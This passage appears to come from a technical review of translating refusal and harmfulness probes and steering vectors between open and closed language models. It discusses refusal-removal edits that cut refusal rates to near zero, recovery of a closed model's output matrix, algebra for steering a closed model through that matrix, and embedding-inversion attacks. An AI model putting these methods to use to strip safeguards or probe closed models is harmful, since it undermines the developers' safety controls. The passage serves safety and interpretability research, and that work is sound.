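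The third concept in the study comes closest to refusal. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model obscure factual questions and separated those it never answered correctly in six tries from the rest. The model had said it didn't know for most of the first group, so the mean difference largely separates declining from answering. Translated probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC. On questions where the model had been giving unstable wrong answers, translated steering vectors produced only 30% to 79% as many extra abstentions as the target model's own vector. Declining for lack of knowledge is not the same as refusing on safety grounds, but if refusal behaves like this concept, a translated vector would steer it noticeably less well than the target's own.

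### Transferring a harmfulness probe

A larger study used labels much closer to harmfulness. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted Procrustes maps for all 30 ordered pairs of six models, using 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. The four main tasks were separating harmful requests from harmless ones, separating unsafe prompts from safe prompts that resemble them, recognising true answers, and recognising hard mathematics problems.

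Mean-difference probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC after translation on the two harm tasks and on mathematics, and about 86% on truthfulness. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on safe prompts of the same kind as those tested, translated probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts and native probes caught 86%. Setting the threshold on ordinary prompts from another dataset instead raised the false-alarm rate on the safe prompts to 31% for translated probes and 27% for native ones. So even a probe whose direction transfers well may need its threshold set on prompts like those it will screen.

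The transferred signal reflected more than vocabulary. On a set of harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench, translated probes scored 0.95, while a classifier based on word counts and another based on a small sentence-embedding model each scored 0.76.

It is less clear what the probes were detecting. Alpman and Altun took activations at the last token before the reply, the position that Zhao and colleagues associate with refusal rather than harmfulness. A probe that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones there could be detecting an upcoming refusal in both models. The labels also describe the prompt rather than the model, so someone who only wants to know whether a prompt is harmful could run it through the open model and use the original probe, without using the target. An auditor who wants to know whether the target represents the prompt as harmful needs evidence from the target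 itself.

#### When the label depends on the target

Alpman and Altun tested one case where the label was a model's own behaviour. In their sycophancy task, the label was whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Logistic-regression probes scored 0.82 in the model they came from and 0.62 after translation. Mean-difference probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

Some of the loss arose because the models gave in on different prompts, so even a perfectly translated probe would predict the wrong model's behaviour. On one subset of prompts, this disagreement accounted for 98% of the mean-difference probes' loss. Across all 300 test prompts, it accounted for 31% and the direction itself accounted for the rest, but that split is highly uncertain.

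Models differ in which requests they refuse, so a translated refusal probe would probably do well on requests that nearly every model refuses and poorly on borderline ones, where an auditor has more to learn.

Alpman and Altun limited their study to reading. They mention earlier attempts to write translated activations or weights into the target, but these preliminary experiments failed their preregistered criteria. Their report is too brief to establish whether the map or the way of inserting its output was at fault, but the failure is consistent with the weaker steering results in the other study.

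### Why maps that fit better can transfer worse

Ridge regression has far more freedom than a rotation, so it should fit the sentences at least as well. It did in Alpman and Altun's experiments, where the average cosine between predicted and actual activations on held-out sentences was 0.71 for ridge and 0.60 for the Procrustes rotation. But probes translated by ridge had a median AUROC of 0.85 across the four main tasks, compared with 0.88 for Procrustes. Neural networks and other nonlinear maps also fitted better than Procrustes but transferred worse.

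Even with more sentences, 20,000 in total, Procrustes still scored higher than ridge on transfer, 0.89 to 0.87. Ridge explained 66% of the variance in held-out activations, while Procrustes, which fits a rotation and one overall scale factor, explained 41%.

The explanation lies in the penalty. Along a direction where the sentences' activations vary by an amount s, measured as a sum of squares, ridge multiplies the unpenalised estimate by

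s/(s + α)

With α = 10, ridge keeps 99% of the estimate for a direction where s is 1,000, but only 9% where s is 1. Directions that hardly vary in neutral text contribute little to the fit, so ridge shrinks them, but a concept of interest may depend on them. In the 20,000-sentence experiment, the top quarter of directions held 97% of the variance, yet about 20% of the squared length of the native truthfulness probes and about 40% of that of the mathematics probes lay outside that quarter. Ridge shrank the bottom quarter seven times as much as the top quarter, whereas Procrustes treats all the directions it covers alike.

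The same reasoning explains why simple probes such as mean differences translated better between models than logistic regression did. Logistic regression often relies on low-variance directions that happen to separate the training examples, and Alpman and Altun found that low-variance directions correspond less well between models. On the safe and unsafe prompts, translated logistic probes scored 0.91 and translated mean differences scored 0.97.

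However, it isn't settled which of the two maps is better. Sadeghi and Becker also tried transferring probes with Procrustes, which performed about as well as ridge in 10 of their 12 comparisons. Ridge did clearly better in the other two, which transferred sentiment into Gemma. A researcher can't choose a map only by how well it fits neutral text, and checking how well it transfers requires labelled examples from the target model.

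The choice of sentences also affects the result. When Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 SQuAD sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages, transfer on the four main tasks hardly changed, but AUROC on an unfamiliar set of prompt-injection attacks rose from 0.78 to 0.89. Using unlabelled text from the same domain as the test raised the truthfulness score from 0.81 to 0.86. Averaging the translated probes from models in several other families closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap to native probes on the three tasks where that gap was large enough to matter.

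### More favourable results on refusal

Two studies transferred refusal itself and reported much stronger steering. In the first, *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) aimed to steer large models with vectors found in small ones. They fitted maps between Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The two models share a family and a tokenizer, so this is an easier test than translating between models from different companies. A refusal-removing vector translated from one model had about the same effect in the other as a vector computed there directly. On multiple-choice questions about other behaviours, translated vectors and the larger model's own vectors also shifted its answers in closely correlated ways.

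The refusal result is based on 15 replies at each steering strength. If half the replies were harmful, the standard error would be 13 percentage points, so a moderate loss in transfer could easily go unnoticed. Bello and colleagues translated a steering vector v as Mv + b, although v is a displacement, so the offset b should cancel. The vector they added to the target therefore included a constant unrelated to refusal. Steering with b alone would have shown whether the constant mattered. They also note that a concurrent study found mixed or negative results for maps of this kind.

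The second study, *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026), translated refusal directions between model families. It described the source model's refusal direction as a mixture of 20 simpler concepts and rebuilt the mixture from the target's own directions for those concepts. Over eight pairs of models, editing the target with the rebuilt direction cut its refusal rate from 92–99% to 0–14%. Scores on mathematics problems stayed within 1.2 points of the original. On one pair, the translated direction lowered refusals by 81 points, compared with 2 points for a random direction.

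Cristofano presents this as transfer without any supervision about refusal from the target, using only benign data on the target side, but the paper's list of concepts contradicts that. One concept contrasts harmful requests with benign ones, another contrasts complying replies with refusals, and a third uses stock refusals as examples of corporate politeness. A researcher who measures these contrasts in the target has already measured something close to its refusal direction. The experiment shows that similar methods can weaken refusal in all these models, but it can't show that the source model supplied the essential information. Repeating it without those three concepts would be a fairer test.

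### Evidence for a shared geometry

All these maps assume that separately trained networks come to represent the world in similar ways, a claim known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Murphy and Brostow tested whether the similarity extends to how activations affect a model's output. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a single rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Across language models, steering with the rotated vectors was 92% as effective as steering with vectors from an unconstrained linear map.

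In one example, they took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a Llama model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the image features of a Qwen vision-language model processing a photograph of a dog. The Qwen model then identified the animal as an elephant.

The 92% comes from comparing two kinds of map and doesn't measure how close either came to the target's own vectors. The language models were also base models, without the training that teaches a chat model to refuse. Even so, the result supports the earlier argument that much of the difference between models is one of orientation. Murphy and Brostow could steer across models because, unlike Gupta and colleagues, they first estimated the rotation.

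Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, offer a reason why mean differences might translate well. They aligned pairs of models with a single rotation, then compared the positions of concepts such as "dog" and "cat" and the displacements between them. Between language models, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for displacements and 0.36 for positions. A mean difference is a displacement between two averages, so it is the kind of vector that agreed better. For networks with random weights, the cosine similarity for displacements was near zero, which suggests that training produces the agreement.

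This may not carry over to refusal, for two reasons. Shang and colleagues rescaled each model's activations before rotating them, so that every retained dimension had equal variance, and a rotation alone might not have aligned the models as well. Their concepts were also everyday categories from an image dataset, while each company trains its models to refuse in its own way. The hypothesis itself remains in dispute, and Shang and colleagues cite recent work that found weaker evidence for convergence under stricter tests and with larger models.

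### What the map saves

All of these studies read the target's internal activations. Steering also required changing them while the model ran. Cristofano edited the target's weights and calls the method "strictly white-box". Murphy and Brostow also needed gradients, which normally require access to the weights.

Someone who can read the target model's activations rarely needs a map from another model. Arditi and colleagues estimated refusal directions from 256 labelled prompts, while Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts to fit their maps and Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens. Fitting even the smallest of these maps therefore takes more runs of the target than finding the direction in it directly. Bello and colleagues also already had a working vector for the target, because they had searched both models for layers where refusal steering worked before fitting a map between them.

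The map reduces the need for labels. To measure by how much, Alpman and Altun trained probes directly on small numbers of labelled examples from the target and estimated how many it took to match a translated mean difference. The AUROC values below for translated and native probes are for mean differences.

| Task | Translated probe | Native probe | Labelled examples needed to match one source model | Needed to match an average of several |
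|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or safe prompt | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4 or fewer | 6 |
| Harmful or harmless request | 0.98 | 0.98 | 19 | More than 64 |
| True or false answer | 0.82 | 0.87 | 21 | 27 |
| Hard or easy mathematics problem | 0.78 | 0.79 | 57 | More than 64 |

These equivalents are rough. A second analysis in the same paper gave about 6, 28, 13 and 53 for a single source model. Either way, a person could write and label that many prompts in an afternoon. Refining the translated probe with a few labelled examples did not help much either. With 16 or fewer examples, the refined probe clearly beat both alternatives on only one of the four tasks.

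Alpman and Altun say retraining on the target is usually better if the original labelled texts are available. They recommend transfer when the texts have been deleted, are confidential or belong to another company. A safety auditor could be in that position. For example, an organisation with a secret collection of dangerous biology prompts could compute a harmfulness probe on an open model and give the provider only the probe and a set of neutral sentences. The provider could then fit the map and run the probe without seeing the prompts. This would require the provider's cooperation and would work better for reading the model than for steering it.

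For an outsider without such help, the nearest substitute is the final activations recovered by Carlini and colleagues' attack, which are distorted by the unknown matrix G. A linear map fitted from an open model to these activations could account for G because it doesn't need the true coordinates, whereas a rotation could do so only if G were also a rotation. Translation would again save little work, because the same outsider could train a classifier on the reconstructed activations of a few dozen labelled prompts. Since providers have closed off that attack, a translation method for today's closed models would have to align them through something users can still obtain, such as text embeddings.

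## What embeddings reveal about a model's internal space

Several companies sell text embeddings, so an outsider can get a vector for almost any passage. Whether those vectors could help locate a refusal or harmfulness direction depends on which model produced them.

### Three kinds of embedding

Researchers use the word "embedding" for three things. An input token vector is the starting value of a token's residual stream. An output vector is a token's row in the output matrix. A text embedding is one vector for a whole passage. It usually comes from an encoder, a separate model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings and is mostly useful for search.

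| Embedding | Source | What an outsider can get for a closed chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Input token vector | The chat model's first matrix | Nothing directly |
| Output vector | The chat model's last matrix | An estimate up to the unknown matrix G, if the API returns enough log-probabilities |
| Text embedding | Usually a separate encoder | Exact vectors, but the encoder's |

Many models "tie" their input and output embedding matrices, meaning that they use one matrix for both jobs, as Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) note in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. Llama 3 models with 8 billion or more parameters keep them separate. In tied models, the output job seems to influence the shared matrix more than the input job does, a finding given in the title of *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026). If a closed model ties its matrices,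 an outsider who recovers the output vectors also has the input vectors, up to the same G and some rescaling.

Text embeddings are the easiest to get and the furthest from the chat model. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) lists OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (3,072 numbers per text) and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 (1,024). Anthropic has no embedding model of its own and refers customers to Voyage AI, so a developer who uses Claude with Voyage embeddings gets vectors from another company's model.

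### Translating text embeddings without matching texts

The maps in the previous section required activations from both models for the same sentences. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between embedding spaces without such pairs. They considered an attacker who has a stolen database of text embeddings but neither the texts nor the encoder that produced the vectors. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the space of an encoder that the attacker can run. They assume that the attacker knows the language of the texts and has many vectors from each encoder, but the two sets can come from entirely different texts.

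vec2vec trains a translator network against a second network that tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. The training also penalises the translator if a vector doesn't return to its starting point after a round trip, or if translation changes how similar the texts' vectors are to one another.

The researchers trained the translator on a million passages per encoder from a dataset of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then translated 8,192 vectors at a time and counted how often the nearest real vector belonged to the same text. For encoders built on different underlying networks, it did 82% to 100% of the time, while guessing would almost never succeed. Encoders all built on BERT, an older language model, hardly needed translation because their vectors already matched nearly perfectly.

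Accuracy depended on the material and the amount of training data. For encoder pairs with different underlying networks, accuracy was 53% to 100% on 800 tweets but only 1% to 60% on 8,192 medical records. Translation into the space of CLIP, whose training included images, found the right match at most 35% of the time. In one test, reducing one encoder's training set to 50,000 vectors still gave 81% accuracy, but reducing it to 10,000 gave 1%.

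A much simpler method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), works about as well as vec2vec. It sorts each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the clusters across encoders by comparing the similarities between them. It then uses the matched clusters to pair up vectors roughly, fits a rotation to the pairs, and repeats the pairing and fitting to improve the map. With 60,000 texts, this reached 96% to 100% on the encoder pairs with different underlying networks. It took less than ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec.

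Dar's result is good evidence that these encoders arrange texts in nearly the same shape. However, all five had between 109 and 278 million parameters and had the same purpose, so the result provides little evidence about how an encoder relates to a large chat model.

#### Information about the texts

The attacker in this scenario learns about the documents. Jha and colleagues compared translated medical records with 2,673 disease descriptions. For pairs of encoders with different underlying networks, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% with the right encoder. They also reconstructed rough versions of 50 company emails, and for some pairs of encoders GPT-4o judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. One reconstruction described an expense report awaiting approval as an "upcoming expense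 statement".

Recovering the exact words can be hard even when the attacker knows the encoder. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that reconstructions of real clinical notes scored 0.009 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the original text on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training on medical text raised the score to 0.052.

None of these methods recovers the encoder's weights or the activations in its inner layers.

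### What an embedding service can show about a chat model

A customer of an embedding service has an easier problem than Jha and colleagues' attacker, because the customer can send the same texts to the service and to an open model. The resulting pairs of embeddings are enough to fit a ridge or Procrustes map, which can translate a harmfulness direction from the open model's space into the service's. The customer could also skip the map and compute the difference between the service's mean embeddings of harmful and harmless requests.

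Either vector would describe how the encoder arranges texts. An encoder does not reply to requests, so it does not refuse them. If a company retrained its chat model to refuse fewer requests, the vectors from a separate encoder would not change. An encoder may separate dangerous subjects from safe ones, but this signal can be weak. In Alpman and Altun's test on JailbreakBench, a classifier using a small encoder's vectors did much worse than harmfulness probes translated between chat models.

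The connection could be closer if a provider made its encoder by retraining its chat model. Some open encoders are made this way, including a 4-billion-parameter one that Jha and colleagues used, which is built on Qwen3. Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuned copies of a model kept nearly the same coordinates, but training for search might change them more than ordinary fine-tuning does. An outsider would need the chat model's activations to check, and having those would make the encoder unnecessary.

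### Moving steering vectors through output vectors

Output vectors belong to the chat model. Lee and colleagues compared token vectors within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Models in each family share a tokenizer but differ in width. For each model, they calculated the cosine between the vectors of every pair of tokens in a set of 20,000, then measured how well these cosines correlated across models.

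The correlations were high for most pairs of GPT-2 models and for the output vectors of Llama 3 models. They were low for the input vectors of Llama models with separate matrices, and for Gemma 2, which the researchers could not explain. Correlations between base Llama models and their instruction-tuned versions were near 1. Models learn most of their refusal behaviour during instruction tuning, so the relative positions of token vectors probably reflect little of it.

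Lee and colleagues used this similarity to move steering vectors between models, with a method they call Emb2Emb. They took the output vectors of 100,000 tokens from a source model and a target model, and used least squares to fit a matrix A:

(target's output vector) ≈ A × (source's output vector)

They then multiplied the source's steering vector by A and added the result to the target's activations. This requires no paired activations, but the experimenter still has to alter the target's activations to steer it.

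Lee and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they measured how likely the model was to choose the answer that showed it over one alternative. In most cases, transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors. In the GPT-2 family, subtracting a transferred toxicity vector usually reduced toxic output about as much as subtracting the target's own. They report the steering results in graphs without summary figures, and they did not test transfers between model families.

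Refusal was one of the seven behaviours, but the test had little to do with harmful requests. In one sample question, the user asks whether there is a God, and replying that the model has no personal beliefs counts as a refusal. These successful transfers are therefore weak evidence that a safety-related refusal direction would also transfer.

#### A problem with the algebra

Output vectors, like probes, act on activations through a dot product, so a map between two models' output vectors follows the probe law from the previous section. However, Emb2Emb applies this map to steering vectors.

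In the earlier example, model B was identical to model A except that its first coordinate was twice as large. To keep the logits the same, the first coordinates of B's output vectors must be half as large. A map fitted to the output vectors therefore turns the steering vector (3, 4) into (1.5, 4) instead of the correct (6, 4). The correct vector raises the score of B's probe, (0.3, 0.8), by 5, but the Emb2Emb vector raises it by only 3.65.

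The error disappears if the two models differ by a rotation, which is probably why the method works as well as it does. Murphy and Brostow found that output vectors have fairly similar arrangements even across five families of open models, with an average CKA of 0.64, compared with almost zero when they shuffled the words. They also used maps fitted to output vectors to transfer steering vectors for single words, then compared each transferred vector's side effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the target model's own vector. The correlation was 0.68 at middle and late layers but only 0.44 to 0.48 between 20% and 33% of the way through the network. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.86 when they fitted the maps to word vectors computed for those early layers.

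A steering vector may also point in a very different direction from the output vectors of the words it promotes. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examined vectors that make a model choose one software tool over another. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, their average cosine with the difference between the output vectors for the tools' names was 0.12, compared with 0.013 for random directions. This is well above chance, but a vector with a cosine of 0.12 has only about 1.4% of its squared length along that difference. If the refusal direction is similar, it does much more than make the model more likely to say "Sorry".

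#### An earlier version of the method

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already transferred a form of steering between models through their output vectors. Its method, LM-Steer, learns a matrix W that changes each output vector e to e + εWe, where ε sets the strength. Han, Xu and colleagues trained W on GPT-2 Large to make its text less toxic. To use W in another model, they fitted a linear map H from that model's output vectors to GPT-2 Large's and replaced W with HᵀWH. The derivation applies H to activations as well as output vectors, so it too is exact only when H is a rotation.

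Han and colleagues scored each prompt by the most toxic of its 25 continuations, then averaged the scores over prompts. In the smallest GPT-2 model, an LM-Steer matrix transferred from another model lowered the average from 0.527 to 0.307, almost as low as the 0.296 from a matrix trained on that model. In GPT-2 Medium, the transferred matrix gave 0.308, while one trained on GPT-2 Medium itself gave 0.215. They note that LM-Steer can't be used with APIs that hide the output vectors.

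### Aligning a surrogate with a recovered output matrix

The attack by Carlini and colleagues offered a possible way around that limit because it recovered a closed model's output matrix W in the form WG. An outsider could try to translate a direction from an open surrogate into the recovered coordinates, which is algebraically possible at the last layer.

Let S be the surrogate's output matrix and δ a steering vector for its final activation. Adding δ changes the surrogate's logits by Sδ. Using only the tokens that both models share, the outsider looks for a vector δ′ that changes the target's logits in the same way:

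WGδ′ ≈ Sδ

The least-squares solution is

δ′ = (WG)⁺Sδ = G⁻¹W⁺Sδ

where the symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which gives the best approximate solution when no exact one exists. The outsider can compute (WG)⁺ without knowing W or G separately. The effect on the target's logits is then

WGδ′ = WW⁺Sδ

so G cancels out. A probe can be translated too. If its weights are a combination of the surrogate's output vectors, the outsider can apply the same combination to the target's logits, and the score does not depend on G.

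Emb2Emb doesn't have this property unless G is a rotation. Suppose the surrogate is a perfect copy of the four-token toy model from the earlier explanation of the attack. The vector (3, 4) raises the surrogate's logits by 3, 4, 7 and 2. With the G from that example, the least-squares formula gives δ′ = (−1, 4), which raises the target's logits by the same amounts. A map fitted to the output vectors gives (3, 7), which raises the target's logits by 10, 7, 17 and 13.

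The calculation needs at least as many suitable shared tokens as the target has dimensions. This should rarely be an obstacle, since Murphy and Brostow found 13,369 common English words that were single tokens in all five of their model families, and many large models have 4,096 or 8,192 dimensions.

No published study appears to have tried this on a closed model. The closest work is probably *Clone What You Can't Steal*, in which Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) reconstructed an output matrix from top-K logits and then trained small student models to imitate the rest of the target. They aimed to copy a model rather than transfer a direction, and their verified target was distilGPT-2, an open model, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*.

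#### Why the result stays at the last layer

The translated vector would be of limited use even if the calculation worked perfectly. Like any steering at the last layer, adding δ′ is equivalent to setting a logit bias, in this case WW⁺Sδ. The outsider can compute Sδ from the surrogate alone. Knowing the target's output matrix only lets them remove the part of Sδ that the target's last layer could not produce.

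Researchers could take a refusal direction from the surrogate's middle layers, calculate its average effect on the surrogate's final activation, and use that effect as δ. This would transfer the direction's effect on word choice to the target, but it would not locate a corresponding direction in the target's middle layers.

The final activations carry some information about the layers before them. In Khilar's toy network, an MLP bent eight-dimensional inputs into a curved surface that spanned 40 dimensions. He examined small patches of the surface and estimated that the inputs had seven or eight dimensions. This was enough to detect an earlier nonlinear layer, but not to recover its weights.

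In this calculation, all the information about refusal comes from the surrogate. If the target refuses different requests from the surrogate or words its refusals differently, the translated vector will be wrong, even if the outsider has recovered the output matrix exactly.

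## How faithfully open models stand in for closed ones

A direction computed on an open model is informative about a closed one only if the two models refuse for similar reasons. Two models can reach the same answer from different parts of a text, so matching answers do not show that their reasons match. Chlenski and colleagues used the log-odds identity to compare open and closed models, and measured agreement on answers separately from agreement on reasons. They tested classification tasks rather than refusal, so their results apply to refusal only by analogy.

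### Measuring agreement

The study covered eleven models: four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers ran the Qwen models and Llama 3.1-8B themselves and could read their activations. They reached the other six only through APIs and counted them as closed, although three are Llama models whose weights anyone can download.

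The main task was BoolQ, in which a model reads a short passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. For each of 3,270 questions, the researchers recorded the log-odds between "true" and "false". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which they call the sentence's attribution. If the log-odds are 3 with the whole prompt and 1 without its second sentence, that sentence has an attribution of 2.

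Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation (r²) between two models' log-odds across all the questions. Attribution fidelity is the r² between their attributions across 27,516 deletions. Both range from 0 to 1 and are unaffected by differences in scale, so two models can score 1 even if one's log-odds are always twice the other's. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

| What the researchers compared | Open with closed | Open with open | All pairs |
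|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Attributions, deleting sentences | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Attributions, deleting single words | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Size of the internal response to deleting a sentence | – | 0.84 | – |
| Direction of the internal response | – | 0.20 | – |

An open model's attributions typically explained 40% of the variation in a closed model's. Pairs ranged from 3% to 56%, and the smallest Qwen model matched the other models poorly on everything. Leaving out the three pairs of Llama 3.1-8B with a larger Llama hardly changed the open-to-closed medians.

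Random variation in the APIs' outputs explains little of the shortfall. The researchers ran every model five more times and calculated that noise alone would leave attribution fidelity at 0.91 or higher. Some of the agreement is trivial. When they shuffled attributions among sentences with the same role and position in prompts that had the same answers, an r² of 0.175 remained, mainly because deleting the question pushes every model away from the answer it gave. For sentences in the passage, the shuffled value was only 0.02 and the real open-to-closed median was 0.37, so the models share some of the reasons for their answers, but far from all of them.

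### Similar size, different direction

For the open models, the researchers could also look at the change in the final activation, Δz, that a deletion causes. Writing v for the difference between the output vectors of "true" and "false", the attribution is

Δz · v = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine between Δz and v)

A deletion can therefore move the activation far without changing the log-odds, if the move is perpendicular to v. The length and the cosine are each measured within a single model, so researchers can compare them across models that use different coordinates.

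Open models agreed closely on the lengths (0.84) and poorly on the cosines (0.20). Much of the agreement on length arises because deleting the instructions moves every model's activation a long way. On passage sentences alone, the gap was smaller, with agreement of 0.60 on the lengths and 0.14 on the cosines. Attributions on those sentences agreed at 0.39, well above the cosines, so poor agreement on direction does not by itself prevent better agreement on attributions.

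Deleting single words lowered the agreement on direction to 0.02. The open models give identical outputs every time, so noise can't explain the drop. This is worrying for anyone using a surrogate to study refusal, because one word can make a harmless request harmful, as when "kill a process" becomes "kill a person".

Attention patterns, which show how much a model draws on each part of the prompt, agreed at 0.90 across open models. But one model's average attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions and about 20% of the variation in the size of those attributions. Two models can therefore have similar attention patterns but respond differently to a change in the text.

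Chlenski and colleagues also applied the true-or-false readout to earlier layers of the open models. Agreement on attributions stayed below about 0.08 for the first 55% of the network, then climbed to about 0.40 at the output. Researchers usually look for refusal directions near the middle, where agreement was only beginning to appear. But the middle layers may encode the answer along a different direction, so the low values there don't prove the models work differently.

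### How much of the agreement is about the answer

Pooling questions with different correct answers makes prediction fidelity look better than it is. Suppose two models' log-odds average +5 on true statements and −5 on false ones, with independent variation of standard deviation 2 around those averages. Over equal numbers of true and false statements, their covariance is 25 and each has a variance of 25 + 4 = 29, so r² is (25/29)² ≈ 0.74. Yet within either group, the first model's log-odds don't help predict the second's.

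On BoolQ, the gap between prediction and attribution fidelity nearly closed when questions were separated by their correct answer. Across all pairs of models, prediction fidelity fell from 0.72 to 0.50 on questions whose answer was "true" and to 0.41 on those whose answer was "false", while attribution fidelity was about 0.43 in both groups. On "true" questions that both models answered correctly, the order reversed, with prediction fidelity at 0.21 and attribution fidelity at 0.56. The researchers treat this reversal as a diagnostic rather than a main result, since keeping only correct answers also narrows the range of log-odds. An earlier ICML abstract by Chlenski and colleagues presented the gap without these qualifications.

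Pooled prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs of models that scored high on it nearly always scored high on attributions too (rank correlation 0.94).

The same inflation would affect measured agreement on refusal. Almost any two safety-trained models refuse blatantly harmful requests and answer requests for recipes, so a test set made up of only these two kinds of request would show high agreement even if the models differed on every borderline request.

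#### Finding the decisive sentence

A surrogate can also be more faithful on some questions than its average suggests. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen's prediction was right 82% of the time. On those same questions, choosing a sentence at random would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shared the most words with the question 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

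The pattern held for the other five API models, with Qwen finding the target's key sentence for 76% to 86% of questions in the top third. The ranking needs nothing from the target. Ranking questions by Qwen's confidence did not work, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence. Qwen also succeeded mostly on "true" answers, which a passage tends to state outright. When a target was wrong and Qwen was right, Qwen found the target's key sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. A surrogate might similarly identify the phrase that triggers a refusal when one phrase is clearly responsible, but an auditor would learn less about refusals that the surrogate doesn't share.

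The effects of changing the system prompt transferred worst between models. On a harder task, in which models judge whether one statement follows from another, the researchers replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives. Average agreement between the models' predictions rose from 0.39 to 0.48, but the resulting shifts in one model's predictions explained only 9% of the variation in another model's shifts. System prompts often contain safety guidelines, so an open model may be a poor guide to how those guidelines affect a closed one.

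### Closed products built on open weights

A surrogate should be much more faithful if the target began as a copy of it. For example, the company Cursor offers its coding model Composer 2.5 only through its own software, but built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Cursor's product page *Composer*. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed the previous version's origin only after users noticed references to Kimi.

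Other companies run customised open models behind their services. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes an Airbnb assistant for guests and hosts that runs on a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb's Chinese models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day, and DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. These details come from a congressional investigation. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists Cursor's owner, Anysphere, as the investigation's third example.

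Outsiders often can't tell which model a product uses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American use of Chinese open-weight models is widespread but hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the developers nothing, so their use of the models would not show up even in spending records. The output-layer signature that Finlayson and colleagues used to identify models could confirm a suspected base model, but only if the product returned enough log-probabilities and its maker had left the output matrix unchanged.

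When a closed product is known to be built on an open model, an outsider can compute refusal and harmfulness directions from the open model's weights. They still can't read or change the product's activations, but they can run a request through the open model and infer how the product probably represents it. This inference is sound only if the company's further training preserved the directions.

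The amount of that training varies widely. Cursor attributes 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5 to its own work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the earlier version was trained, with continued pretraining mostly on code, then a short round of fine-tuning, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

### Whether safety directions survive further training

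The best evidence comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on ordinary data, such as general instructions, code and school mathematics, producing 138 new models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

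The researchers trained harmfulness probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They measured separation as the distance between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread within the groups. At the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues had located harmfulness, the probes kept 97% to 113% of their original separation in every model. One fine-tuned model complied with 92% of harmful requests but still represented them differently from harmless ones.

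At the last template marker, just before the reply, the probes kept a median of 87% of their separation in models that still refused, but only 38% in models that had become more compliant. Mean differences showed the same pattern. In the more compliant models, the refusal direction kept 43% of its separation and the harmfulness direction kept all of it. The requests that a model then answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

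Some of the change before the reply is unrelated to safety, since a probe for request length also lost separation there, keeping 58% in the more compliant models and 72% in the others. The near-perfect results at the request are also somewhat inflated, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. The original probes were less accurate on prompts from new sources, and in the more compliant models they kept 84% of their separation at the request and 46% before the reply.

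These results support using a public base model to study what a product recognises as harmful, but count against using it to study what the product refuses. They apply best to lightly customised models. Cao and colleagues trained each model for only 200 steps and did not test reinforcement learning, so their study does not show what a product like Composer retains from its base.

#### A similar direction with a different role

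A refusal direction can lose its influence even if its orientation stays roughly the same. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests. The table compares each final model's refusal direction with the original one and gives the share of refusals that disappeared when the researchers ablated the final model's direction.

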